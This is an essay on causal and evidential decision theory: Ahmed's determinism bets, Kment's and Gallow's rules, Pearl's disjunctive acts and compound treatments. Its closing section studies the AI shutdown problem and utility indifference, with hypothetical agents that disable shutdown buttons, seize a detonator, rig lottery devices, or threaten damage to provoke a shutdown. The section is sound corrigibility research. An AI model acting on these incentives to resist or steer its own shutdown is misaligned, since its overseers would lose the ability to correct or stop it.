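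Gallow tests this on two choices between bets, adapted from Ahmed's. In one, bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, while bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. The agent is certain that there are no miracles, so it should take A. On Lewis's account, switching bets would have required a miracle. An agent that took A would therefore have won $11 by taking B, and an agent that took B would have won nothing by taking A, so B looks better whichever bet the agent takes. On Gallow's account, A is worth $10 and B is worth $1. His semantics gives equally sensible values in the other choice, where the bets are on initial conditions of which the agent is certain.

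It doesn't seem to help with Ahmed's original bet, in which the agent doesn't know whether P is true. P names the laws it uses, so it concerns only what the past was like, as Schwarz says of a similar proposition in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*. If supposing a different act doesn't change the past, it doesn't change whether P is true, and the agent raises its arm. Kment finds that a related proposal fails on this bet in the same way. On that proposal, the nearest worlds keep both the past and the laws, even if such worlds are impossible.

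The semantics gives no answer when one bet depends on both facts. Gallow considers a bet that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions were as the agent believes. The semantics can't evaluate this bet because no correct model contains everything it depends on. Gallow replies that this is a puzzle about counterfactuals, not a counterexample to causal decision theory, because it is unclear whether the combined proposition is outside the agent's control. Someone who leaves a coin in her pocket has no control over whether "it doesn't land heads" is true, or over whether "it doesn't land tails" is true, but she could have stopped them from both being true by flipping it. The reply is fair, but it leaves open what an agent facing the bet should choose.

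### Discarding worlds that rule out the act

Kment starts from the principle that an agent should accept every fact it takes its decision not to influence. These *unaffected facts* include the past, the laws and those parts of the future that don't depend on the decision. Considering worlds where they fail is, for Kment, a form of wishful thinking. To suppose an act, the agent takes two steps:

1. It discards every world whose unaffected facts are incompatible with the act, and scales up the credences of the rest so that they sum to one.
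2. It moves the probability of each remaining world in which it does something else to worlds with the same unaffected facts in which it performs the act.

In Ahmed's bet, supposing that the agent raises its arm discards every world where P is true, so raising it is worth −$1. Supposing that the agent keeps its arm down discards the worlds where P is false, so keeping it down is worth $1. The agent keeps its arm down and wins. The rule also gives the right answer to the reworded bet.

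If the agent is certain that unaffected facts settle its choice, this rule is the same as conditioning, because the only worlds compatible with an act are those in which the agent performs it. If the agent is certain that those facts leave every act open, the first step discards nothing and the rule agrees with ordinary causal decision theory. If the agent is unsure, the value of an act is an average of its evidential and causal values, weighted by how likely it is that the facts settle the choice or leave it open, given that the act is possible.

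In Newcomb's problem, this makes the verdict depend on whether unaffected facts settle the choice or only nearly settle it. With the same predictor and credences as before, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 if they settle it, as it is under conditioning. If they only make one choice 99.99 per cent probable, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000, as it is under imaging. Critics object that such a small difference in the facts shouldn't change the values so much. Kment replies that the probability of the million, given that an act is possible, also jumps when the facts go from nearly settling the choice to settling it. This explains the jump in value, but not why an agent should care so much about the difference. The rule also seldom favours two-boxing, the usual verdict of causal decision theorists. If the predictor is equally accurate in both situations, a credence of only about 0.2 per cent that unaffected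 facts settle the choice is enough to favour one-boxing.

In Ahmed's bet on L, Kment's rule favours affirming L in some versions and denying it in others. Suppose that exactly one of three blackboards carries a true message about L:

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and with the past it requires the agent to deny L | 0.6 |
| L is true, and with the past it requires the agent to affirm L | 0.1 |
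| L is false, and the agent has a 1/7 chance of affirming it | 0.3 |

When the agent supposes that it affirms L, it discards the 0.6, and L is true with probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. When it supposes that it denies L, it discards the 0.1, and L is false with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. So it should deny L, although its credence in L is 0.7. Imaging with the past fixed also favours denying L, by 0.4 to 0.1, whereas conditioning favours affirming it, by 0.7 to 0.3. Kment finds the recommendation to deny L plausible on reflection. Others may see it as a reason to doubt the rule, since the agent bets against a theory that it thinks is probably true and that it cannot influence.

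### Discarding outcomes that would break the laws

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson developed a law-abiding version of causal decision theory. As Kment describes it, the agent ignores an outcome of an act if the agent is certain that the two could occur together only by breaking the actual laws, and then scales up the probabilities of the act's other outcomes. In Ahmed's bet, an agent certain of determinism knows that it could raise its arm and win $10 only by breaking the laws, so it ignores that outcome. Raising the arm is then worth −$1, and by the same reasoning keeping it down is worth $1.

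To handle the bet on L, the theory needs a further change, and Sandgren and Williamson offer two options, allowing impossible nearest worlds or denying that the bet is a genuine decision. Kment's main objection applies to both. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 0.4 chance of heads, and the agent hasn't seen the result. Raising the arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act can lawfully win or lose, so the agent has no outcome to ignore. The theory therefore values raising the arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, which favours raising it. But P is false whenever the arm goes up, so raising it wins only on heads, while keeping it down wins on tails, which is more likely.

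With p = 0.5, the rules give these values in dollars:

| Rule | Ahmed's bet: raise | Ahmed's bet: keep down | Coin version: raise | Coin version: keep down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, past fixed | 4.50 | −4.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Imaging, laws fixed | −1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gallow's semantics | 4.50 | −4.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Kment's rule | −1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Law-abiding theory | −1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
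| Conditioning | −1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The law-abiding theory fails on the coin version because it keeps or discards each outcome as a whole. The outcome "raise the arm and win" includes both lawful worlds where the coin landed heads and unlawful worlds where P is true, so the theory keeps them all. Kment's rule removes the unlawful worlds individually.

James Joyce responds to a similar bet by arguing that an agent has no real choice if the past and the laws settle what it does, so it should evaluate its acts on the assumption that the past and the laws don't settle them. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. The first option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. An agent that is nearly certain of determinism but follows Joyce's reasoning would choose the second option to win $1.

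There may be no rule that a traditional causal decision theorist can fully accept. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them can recommend both affirming well-supported deterministic laws in a simple bet and taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. Kment's rule avoids the conflict by not recommending two-boxing in deterministic cases.

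### News about the outcome of a choice

Reliable news from the future raises the same question without determinism. Gallow calls knowledge of a future event *foreknowledge* when the event itself causes someone to have that knowledge now. In one of Gallow's examples, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and an oracle tells the agent that the coin will land tails. An agent that supposes it bets and uses the coin's chances values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, so it takes a bet that it knows it will lose. Gallow avoids this by keeping the result fixed, because betting has no influence on how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −$50.

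The remedy doesn't apply when the act influences what the news is about. Suppose the agent must flip either a black coin, with a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white one, with a 2/3 chance of tails. Flipping black wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails, while flipping white pays nothing either way. The oracle says that the coin the agent flips will land tails. In worlds where the agent flips black, it loses $90. In worlds where it flips white, the news was about the white coin, so flipping black would have been worth $30 on average. If the agent's credence that it will flip black is b, the expected value of flipping black is 30 − 120b dollars. It should therefore flip black if b is below 1/4 and white if b is above 1/4, but deciding to follow this recommendation changes b and can reverse the recommendation.

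Gallow regards this instability as an old defect of causal decision theory that also arises without foreknowledge. The calculation depends on leaving unchanged any world where the agent already performs the supposed act. If an intervention instead recomputed every flip from the coin's bias, flipping black would have a value of $30 whatever the agent expected to do, and the agent would be led to choose a guaranteed loss. Gallow's rule is an improvement, but under it an agent that starts out confident of flipping white should still flip black.

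The order in which an agent learns and supposes also matters. On Christmas Eve, a child knows that one of two gifts contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. One gift is for her and the other is for her sister, and she must put a sticker on one of them. She gives each of the four combinations of toy and sticker a credence of 1/4. An oracle then tells her that the gift with the sticker will be the one with the toy. If she first conditions on this news and then images on stickering a gift, her probability of having the toy is 0.5, whichever gift it is. Hitchcock has her suppose first and then condition on the news, which makes the probability 1 if she stickers her own gift and 0 if she stickers her sister's.

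Gallow sides with the first order, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. If the child valued the toy at $100 and had to pay $90 to sticker her own gift, someone who could see inside both gifts would think she was wasting her money.

Stern includes the foreknowledge in the supposition. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells a would-be smoker that his lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the man should smoke, since his lungs will blacken whatever he does. Gallow replies that this doesn't follow from the prediction. If nothing except smoking is likely to blacken the man's lungs, they will blacken because he smokes, and he would probably have stayed healthy if he hadn't.

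Gallow's simplest case shows the difficulty with Stern's rule. An agent can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says that it will take the $100. To evaluate taking the $1, the agent would have to suppose that it takes only the $1 and also that it takes only the $100. It could suppose one and then the other, letting the later supposition override the earlier one. But if the oracle says instead that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes, supposing that it takes the $1 doesn't override the news, and the two options come out equally good. An agent should therefore keep news fixed only where its act doesn't influence the reported events. It can still use other news to set its credences before it supposes anything.

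### What the evidential theorist gets right

Conditioning needs no list of fixed facts. It never moves probability to a world the agent has ruled out, so it never counts a prize the agent is sure can't be won. With this one rule, an evidential decision theorist keeps his arm down, affirms L, declines the bet on the fair coin and flips the white coin, whereas causal decision theorists have to change their theory in a different way for nearly every case.

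Ahmed also offers a good explanation of what goes wrong when the agent raises its arm. People tend to picture a choice as having one past and several possible futures, but he thinks an agent should regard itself as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts too. Those past differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but in his bet one of them is worth money.

Ahmed's bet doesn't show that conditioning is right in general. Keeping the past fixed in that bet gives probability to a combination that the agent is certain never occurs. The patient, however, gives a credence of 0.07 to being well and taking the treatment. A causal decision theorist can accept the evidential diagnosis for impossible combinations and reject it for uncommon ones. Kment's rule makes this distinction. The sticker case is another reason for caution about conditioning, which would have the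 child pay up to $100 to put the sticker on her own gift.

### Checking the list of fixed facts

Before relying on a causal rule, an agent can list everything it intends to keep fixed, including the past, the laws or equations, and any news it has accepted. For each act, it should then look for a world it hasn't ruled out in which the act occurs and everything on the list holds. Checking the items one at a time isn't enough. Yesterday's state of the universe is compatible with a raised arm, and so are the laws, but the agent gives half its credence to worlds where the two together rule it out.

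The bet on the fair coin passes because the coin can land tails whether or not the agent bets. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor is fallible and nothing on the list settles the choice. The patient's list passes if it contains her illness status and the recovery equation but omits the equation for treatment, which her intervention replaces. The list for the $1 fails if it includes the news that the agent will take the $100.

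If an act fails the check, the agent has to remove a fact from the list or discard the worlds where the clash occurs. It should calculate the expected utilities under each of these remedies. If the same act is best under all of them, the clash doesn't affect which act the agent should choose. If the best act changes, as it does in Ahmed's bet, the agent needs a reason for its choice of fixed facts before it can rely on the result.

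## Acts that leave more than one value open

Every act so far has set a variable to a single value, as when a patient takes the treatment or an agent takes both boxes. Many plans and instructions are less specific. Someone may decide to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, or to paint a wall either green or purple. Such a *disjunctive act* sets a variable to one of several values without specifying which. Imaging gives a disjunctive act an expected utility, but intervention in a causal model does not.

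### An equation with two solutions

Suppose X can take the values x1, x2 and x3. For do(X = x2), an agent replaces the equation for X with X = x2. For do(X = x2 or X = x3), the replacement would have two solutions for every setting of the background variables, and the agent can't recompute the other variables until it knows which one holds. Pearl explains that the structural definition requires a unique solution before and after the intervention. Disjunctive acts are therefore undefined even in a model that specifies every equation and every probability.

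The agent could fill the gap by stating, for each value of the unaffected variables, how probable x2 and x3 would be if an act ruled out x1. But these probabilities may be unrelated to how often x2 and x3 occurred before. The agent would also need separate probabilities for every set of values that an act might leave open, and a variable with ten values has 1,013 sets of two or more.

Imaging needs only a set of nearest worlds in which the supposition is true, and "X is x2 or x3" is true in some worlds just as "X is x2" is. Pearl keeps the two provisions that make imaging agree with intervention, so each excluded world's probability goes to remaining worlds with the same values of the unaffected variables Z, in proportion to their credences. Take a remaining world in which X = x, Y = y and Z = z, where x is either x2 or x3:

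1. The excluded worlds with the same z have a total credence of P(x1, z).
2. The remaining world receives a share of P(x, y, z) / P(x2 or x3, z).
3. With its original credence added, it has P(x, y, z) × [P(x2 or x3, z) + P(x1, z)] / P(x2 or x3, z).
4. The sum in square brackets is P(z), so the new probability is P(x, y, z) / P(x2 or x3 | z).

This is the do formula with the probability of two values as its divisor instead of the probability of one. As with a single value, it amounts to conditioning separately for each value of Z. Adding up the worlds in which Y = y gives:

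P(y \ x2 or x3) = Σ_z P(z) [r2(z) P(y | x2, z) + r3(z) P(y | x3, z)]

Here r2(z) is P(x2 | z) / [P(x2 | z) + P(x3 | z)], and r3(z) is 1 − r2(z).

Pearl shows that the formula describes a policy in which whoever carries out the act observes Z, chooses between x2 and x3 at random in the ratio P(x2 | z) to P(x3 | z), and then performs the chosen act. An agent that uses imaging therefore assumes this policy, which may not be what the instruction meant. A decorator told to paint a wall green or purple may use whichever paint is cheaper, however often people have painted such walls green.

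### The taxi drivers

In Pearl's example, diners who had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 say they should have asked the taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. When drivers choose, they take 80 per cent of passengers to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent to each of the others. If the diners know only this, they have no unaffected variable to keep fixed, and imaging is the same as conditioning. The 0.8 probability on restaurant 1 splits equally between the other two, so a driver told to avoid restaurant 1 goes to each of them with probability 0.5.

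Now suppose there are two types of driver. Ten per cent are paid by restaurant 3 and take everyone there. The rest go to restaurant 1 with probability 8/9 and to restaurant 2 with probability 1/9.

| Driver | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by restaurant 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Unpaid | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All drivers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The totals are the same as before, but the type of driver is an unaffected variable, because telling a driver to avoid restaurant 1 doesn't change who is driving. The 0.8 all comes from unpaid drivers, who never go to restaurant 3, so it all moves to restaurant 2. In the formula, r2 is 0 for paid drivers and 1 for unpaid ones, so the probability of reaching restaurant 2 is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

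This can reverse a decision. Suppose that on another evening the chance of a good meal is 0.7 at restaurant 1, 0.9 at restaurant 2 and 0.3 at restaurant 3, whoever drives, and that the diners care only about the meal.

| Driver type | Reach restaurant 2 | Reach restaurant 3 | Good meal, if told to avoid restaurant 1 | Good meal at restaurant 1 | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | restaurant 1 |
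| Modelled | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | avoid restaurant 1 |

The instruction is better than going to restaurant 1 whenever it leads to restaurant 2 with a probability above 2/3.

Suppose the diners know about the two types of driver, fall asleep in the taxi and learn on waking only that the driver hasn't taken them to restaurant 1. Half of such journeys are with paid drivers, so they should give each of the other restaurants a credence of 0.5. Their credence that they have a paid driver rises from 0.1 to 0.5, just as the patient's credence in illness rose when she conditioned on taking the treatment. Instructing the driver gives them no such evidence, so 0.5 is the wrong credence in that case. Pearl notes that both sides accept this in principle, but an imaging theorist who has no variable for driver type has nothing to hold fixed and ends up conditioning.

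The error can also change which restaurant diners consider more likely. If restaurant 3 paid 20 per cent of drivers, diners who ignored the drivers' types would assign probabilities of about 0.69 to restaurant 3 and 0.31 to restaurant 2, while diners who modelled the types would assign 0.2 to restaurant 3 and 0.8 to restaurant 2.

### Is the sensitivity a fault?

In Pearl's dialogue, a structural theorist holds that we can't infer from the 80, 10 and 10 per cent figures what drivers do when their choice shrinks from three restaurants to two. The imaging theorist replies that a driver who prefers restaurant 2 to restaurant 3 is unlikely to reverse that preference just because restaurant 1 is unavailable. But even if every driver keeps the same ratio of choices between the remaining restaurants, the ratio among drivers as a whole can change, as it does with the two types. Acts that set a single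 value don't have this problem. For example, the chance of a good meal under do(restaurant 2) is 0.9 however many types of driver there are.

A driver's own ratio may change too. Suppose that unpaid drivers like restaurant 1 because it is beside a busy taxi rank, and that restaurant 3 is on the same street. If every driver who would have gone to restaurant 1 goes to restaurant 3 instead, the instruction leads to restaurant 2 only 10 per cent of the time and is worth 0.36. The formula still gives 0.84, because it uses the drivers' past choices and not their reasons.

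The imaging theorist regards this sensitivity as a virtue. On this view, imaging describes what an agent should believe, so an agent that believes in the two types should also believe in the 9 to 1 odds. An agent with no reason to prefer this story to any other can do no better than equal odds. The imaging theorist adds that structural models also contain quantities that depend on the mechanism, such as the probability that a treatment makes a difference to a person's outcome. Structural theorists call that probability well defined in a full model and only unidentified in a partial one, so it seems inconsistent for them to call disjunctive acts undefined in both.

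The structural theorist then gives an interval for the probability of a good meal, from 0.3 under do(restaurant 3) to 0.9 under do(restaurant 2). To get a single number, the model must include how each driver chooses when there are fewer options, and the default assumption that the overall ratio stays the same is "utterly ad hoc". The interval still settles some decisions. If restaurant 1 served a good meal only 20 per cent of the time, the diners should avoid it whatever the driver would do. If it did so 70 per cent of the time, they would need to know more about the drivers to decide.

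Pearl's interval can be too narrow when the choice depends on something that also affects the outcome. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient. Drug A cures 90 per cent of one type and 30 per cent of the other, and drug B does the reverse. Giving everyone A cures 60 per cent, as does giving everyone B, so both ends of the interval are 0.6. But a doctor told to prescribe A or B could match the drug to the patient and cure 90 per cent, or always mismatch them and cure 30 per cent. If doctors who prescribed either drug in the past always matched it to the patient, the imaging formula gives 0.9. Choosing the worst and best act for each value of Z (here, the patient's type) before averaging gives a safe interval of 0.3 to 0.9.

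The two examples also differ in whether the agent should leave the choice open. The diners would do better to name restaurant 2, since the driver knows nothing useful about the food that they don't. A health service that can't tell the two types of patient apart may do better to let a doctor choose. Leaving a value open can be better than naming the best one only if the later choice will depend on information that the agent lacks.

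An imaging theorist may also decline to give the disjunctive act a value. Pearl reports Joyce's reservation that the formula presupposes a determinate set of nearest worlds for "x2 or x3" from every starting world, and that finding this set would take a great deal of information. For a journey that ended at restaurant 1, the nearest alternative might be the driver's second choice, which could be restaurant 2 on some nights and restaurant 3 on others. Diners who don't know the driver's second choice can consistently accept imaging and refuse to use the formula. The two positions are therefore closer than the dialogue suggests, because under both the diners need to find out how drivers respond.

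### Treatments that come in several versions

Epidemiologists face the same problem when people can receive a treatment in many ways. Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele's *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) calls such treatments *compound treatments* and gives preventing obesity as an example. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts an argument by Hernán and Taubman that lowering people's body mass index (BMI) may affect mortality differently depending on whether they exercise or have liposuction. Observational researchers don't know how each person reached a BMI of 20, so on this view the question of what would happen to someone assigned that BMI is too vague.

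*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that researchers could then no longer study states such as obesity as causes, although they have done so successfully in the past. Its follow-up, *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al*, adds that Pearl would see no intrinsic difficulty in defining the effects of obesity, because his theory permits any logically possible change to a variable. That is true of a model with a variable for BMI and none for how people reach it. But if the model includes the method, and only exercise and surgery are available, reaching a BMI of 20 means exercising or having surgery, so the act is disjunctive. The same act can therefore set a single value in a coarse model and leave more than one value open in a finer one.

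When a treatment is described coarsely, the assumption of *consistency* can fail. Consistency means that a person who received a treatment has the same outcome they would have had if assigned to it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting breastfeeding. Some mothers who start will stop within three months, and some will use a bottle or supplement the milk. If researchers assigned mothers to start, the proportions doing each of these might be different, and so might the babies' weights at three months.

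Sometimes only one side of a comparison is disjunctive. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that donor livers vary in quality, so a transplant has several versions, whereas going without has only one.

In the eAppendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) proposes a criterion for when such variation matters. By this criterion, a hypothetical intervention is well defined for a given outcome if each person in the population would have a unique value of that outcome, or a definite distribution of values, under it. If restaurants 2 and 3 served equally good food, "restaurant 2 or 3" would pass this test for the quality of the meal. If the chances of a good meal are 0.9 at restaurant 2 and 0.3 at restaurant 3, it passes only if something fixes how often the driver goes to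 each. VanderWeele and Hernan (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, extend the standard statistical framework, which assumed only one version of each treatment, to cover several.

An estimate for a compound treatment depends on the mix of versions people received, so a decision-maker can't safely apply it where the mix is different. Suppose diners in the original town find that telling drivers to avoid restaurant 1 leads to a good meal 84 per cent of the time. In another town with identical restaurants, restaurant 3 pays 60 per cent of the drivers. The same instruction there leads to a good meal with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so visitors who relied on the first town's figure would wrongly avoid restaurant 1.

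### Writing the policy into the act

An agent can avoid the ambiguity by making the policy part of the act. In *Inverse Probability Weighted Estimation of Risk Under Representative Interventions in Observational Studies*, Young, Logan and colleagues (2019) do this for "always exercise at least 30 minutes per day", which many precise interventions could achieve. They use *representative interventions*, a special case of interventions that draw each person's treatment at random from a distribution that may depend on the person's history. If that distribution matches the exercise times of people with the same history who already exercise at least 30 minutes per day, the calculation has the same form as the imaging formula, with history in place of Z.

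There are other ways to specify the policy. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (2024) distinguishes *dynamic regimes*, in which treatment depends on a person's characteristics, from *stochastic interventions*, in which treatment is drawn from a chosen distribution. It adopts a third approach, in which the new treatment is a function of the one the person actually received. A driver could follow the imaging policy this way by redrawing only on journeys that would have ended at restaurant 1. The chances of reaching each restaurant would be the same as if the driver redrew on every journey.

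One reason for these definitions is that standard methods require *positivity*, which means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. The paper warns that this probably fails for most treatments with many possible values. The imaging formula can fail for the same reason, as the do formula did for acts with credence zero. If some drivers always went to restaurant 1, r2 would be 0 divided by 0 for them. A rule such as "go to the restaurant nearest to the one you would have chosen" would still determine where they go.

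### Counterfactual spaces

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, build the choice of a distribution into the definition of an intervention. Their framework gives the agent a *causal kernel* for each set of variables, which states the probabilities that would result from setting those variables to any given values. To intervene, the agent chooses a distribution Q over the values and averages the results. For a single variable X with finitely many values, this is:

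P(y | do(X, Q)) = Σ_x Q(x) K_x(y)

Here K_x(y) is the probability of y when the agent sets X to x. In an ordinary intervention, Q gives one value a probability of 1. For the diners, the result is 0.60 if Q gives restaurant 2 a probability of 0.5, and 0.84 if Q gives it 0.9. A distribution over restaurants is enough here because the meal doesn't depend on the driver. In the example of the two drugs, Q would have to be a joint distribution over patient type and drug, because the outcome depends on whether they match.

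Imposing a distribution on a variable differs from leaving the variable alone, even if it already has that distribution. In an example from Park and colleagues, 64 per cent of students attend a revision class and 62 per cent pass the exam. The pass rate would be 64 per cent if everyone had to attend and 60 per cent if nobody could. Choosing 64 per cent of students by lot to attend would give a pass rate of about 62.6 per cent rather than 62. The gap is small here, but it would be large in Vassend's finely tuned system, which works only when one component matches another.

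The framework also covers questions about what would have happened to someone whose outcome we already know. It assigns a probability to every pair of a factual world and a counterfactual one. In the example's tables, a student who skipped the class and failed has a probability of passing in the counterfactual world of about 0.18 if we know nothing about attendance there, 0.20 if we learn that the student attends (conditioning), and 0.24 if someone makes the student attend (intervention).

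These tables can be read as a form of imaging. If we divide each factual world's row in the table for making students attend by the row's total, we get the share of that world's probability that moves to each counterfactual world, as in Gärdenfors's general rule. But Lewis required a world where the act already occurs to keep all its probability, and in this table such a world loses some. A student who attended and passed would pass with a probability of only about 0.91 if made to attend. Park and colleagues allow this because they let the modeller decide how much two worlds have in common, whereas in structural models the two worlds must share every background value and every equation that the intervention doesn't replace.

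This generality requires the agent to supply more information. Even with only two variables in each of two worlds, a complete specification needs a kernel for each of 16 sets of variables, and the axioms constrain these kernels without determining them. A causal graph would let an agent derive many of them from its credences. The framework also has no default for a disjunctive act, so diners who want to evaluate "restaurant 2 or 3" must still supply Q, which requires knowing how the drivers would respond.

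## Agents made indifferent by conditioning on an event

Besides its own acts, an agent can suppose an event that someone else brings about, such as a person pressing its off switch. Several proposals for controlling artificial agents depend on how the agent does this. Their designers want people to be able to switch the agent off, so they give it an objective that makes it choose its acts as if nobody ever would.

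The philosopher Thornley describes the *shutdown problem* as designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Agents with almost any goal have a reason to keep running, because they will usually achieve more that way. An agent that can think of disabling the button, or of talking people out of pressing it, therefore has a reason to do so.

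In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes making the AI value being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. If it did turn against people, it would then probably leave the explosives alone, since a plan that ignores them is simpler.

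An *indifference-based agent* has an objective built so that it gains nothing by changing the probability of a chosen event. Let s = 1 if someone presses the button and s = 0 if nobody does. The agent should maximise an ordinary utility function u if s = 0, and another function v, which rewards a safe shutdown, if s = 1. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to preserve the switch between the two functions even if it can modify itself.

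### Four acts and a shutdown button

Suppose the agent can do one of four things:

- Work normally, which earns a u of 10.
- Disable the button. This takes some effort, so u is 9, but nobody can then press it.
- Build a lottery device. The agent buys a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of a prize worth 100 and builds a machine that presses the button if the ticket loses. A losing ticket has a u of 0.
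- Delegate to a helper that ignores shutdown. This raises u to 11, but v is −20 if someone presses the button, because the helper carries on.

In every other case v is 0. The simplest objective counts u if nobody presses the button and v if somebody does.

| Act | Chance of a press | u without a press | v after a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Disable the button | 0 | 9 | – | 9 |
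| Build the lottery device | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Delegate | 0.2 | 11 | −20 | 4.8 |

The agent disables the button, giving up 1 unit of u to avoid a 0.2 chance of losing 10.

The designers could add a fixed reward c whenever someone presses the button. Working would then be worth 8 + 0.2c, which beats disabling the button if c is above 5. But the lottery device would be worth 1 + 0.99c, and the agent would build it if c were above about 8.9. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that, in general, an agent that can make a press less likely by giving up some utility will do so if the reward is low enough, and one that can make a press more likely in the same way will do so if the reward is high enough. An agent that wants a press but can't reach the button might do harm to get its programmers to press it.

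A value of c between 5 and 8.9 works for these four acts, but only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If good luck added 10 to the u of both working and disabling the button, the agent would disable it again unless c exceeded 15.

### The compensating payment

*Utility indifference* replaces the fixed reward with a payment that depends on the act. In the version that Soares and colleagues set out, the agent performs an act a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then performs a final act. Its utility is:

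U = u, if s = 0

U = v + f(a), if s = 1

f(a) = E[u | s = 0; a] − E[v | s = 1; a]

E stands for an expected value. The semicolon marks the act that the agent supposes and the vertical bar marks the event on which it conditions. The payment gives the agent what it would have expected to earn without a press, and takes away what it expects to earn from v after one. We can find the value of an act in three steps:

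1. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[u | s = 0; a].
2. If somebody presses it, the agent expects E[v | s = 1; a] + f(a). The two v terms cancel and leave E[u | s = 0; a].
3. The agent expects the same amount in both cases, so their probabilities make no difference:

E[U; a] = E[u | s = 0; a]

If the button is pressed, an agent that works receives a payment of 10 − 0 = 10, so working is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 10) = 10. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the agent no longer gains by doing it.

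The payment doesn't affect what the agent does after a press. The first act has already fixed the payment by then, so it adds the same amount to the utility of every final act, and the agent maximises v and shuts down. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the payment depends on what the agent will do after a press and the agent decides that by maximising a utility that includes the payment.

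*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a game with two boxes. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. But an attendant first adjusts the money in the blue box to match the red one. The player should therefore put all $100 in the red box, and has no reason to care how the coin lands. Similarly, the agent chooses its first act entirely for the case in which nobody presses the button.

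The agent's credences haven't changed, and it still assigns probability 0.2 to a press if it works. But it chooses as if it had conditioned on nobody pressing the button, which would move all the probability of a press to worlds without one. This is separate from how it supposes its acts. An agent can use a causal rule to work out the probability of a press under each act and then, because of the payment, choose as if it had conditioned on no press.

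Because the payment is calculated by conditioning, it can be undefined when an event has probability zero. If an act made a press certain, E[u | s = 0; a] would be undefined, and so would the act's value. Disabling the button makes E[v | s = 1; a] undefined, but the payment is then never due, so the designers can set it to anything.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate the method as an algorithm, with R^N for u, R^S for v, and H = 0 for a request to shut down. Its last line adds the payment to R^N after a request, but according to the derivation it should be added to R^S. This must be a misprint, because the payment subtracts the expected value of R^S, and without R^S nothing would cancel that term. An agent built from the line as printed would keep working after a request and collect the payment too. Working would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 12, and its value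 would rise towards 20 as a request became more likely.

### The lottery device

With the payment, the four acts are worth 10, 9, 100 and 11, in the order of the table, so the agent builds the lottery device.

The device leaves the button unpressed only if the ticket wins, so conditioning on no press makes a win certain. The 0.99 probability of "ticket loses, button pressed" moves to "ticket wins, button unpressed". Benja Fallenstein calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive" because the agent acts as if it could make an arbitrarily unlikely event happen by arranging for the button to be pressed if the event doesn't happen.

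The agent knows that the ticket will probably lose and that the machine will then press the button, but it gets 100 in that case, as if the ticket had won. The 100 exists only in the agent's objective, so nobody else gets the prize. For the designers, the device almost always turns a useful agent into one that has shut itself down.

Soares and colleagues give a smaller example in which the agent's utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. Building a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the coin must then have landed heads if the button is unpressed. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would have a reason to remove it. This incentive could be dangerous in other settings. If programmers tended to shut the agent down after events that it regarded as very good news,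 it would gain by changing that tendency. If it couldn't reach its own button, it could commit itself to doing damage after bad news so that the programmers would press it.

Soares and colleagues compare this with the "managing the news" for which Lewis criticised evidential decision theory. Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, gives an example in which managing the news is expensive. An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether the scandal is coming, and sends an e-mail asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. The agent knows all this. Given the e-mail, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so conditioning on paying gives a loss of $100 million and conditioning on refusing gives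 a loss of $150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, and loses $100.2 million on average, while an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million.

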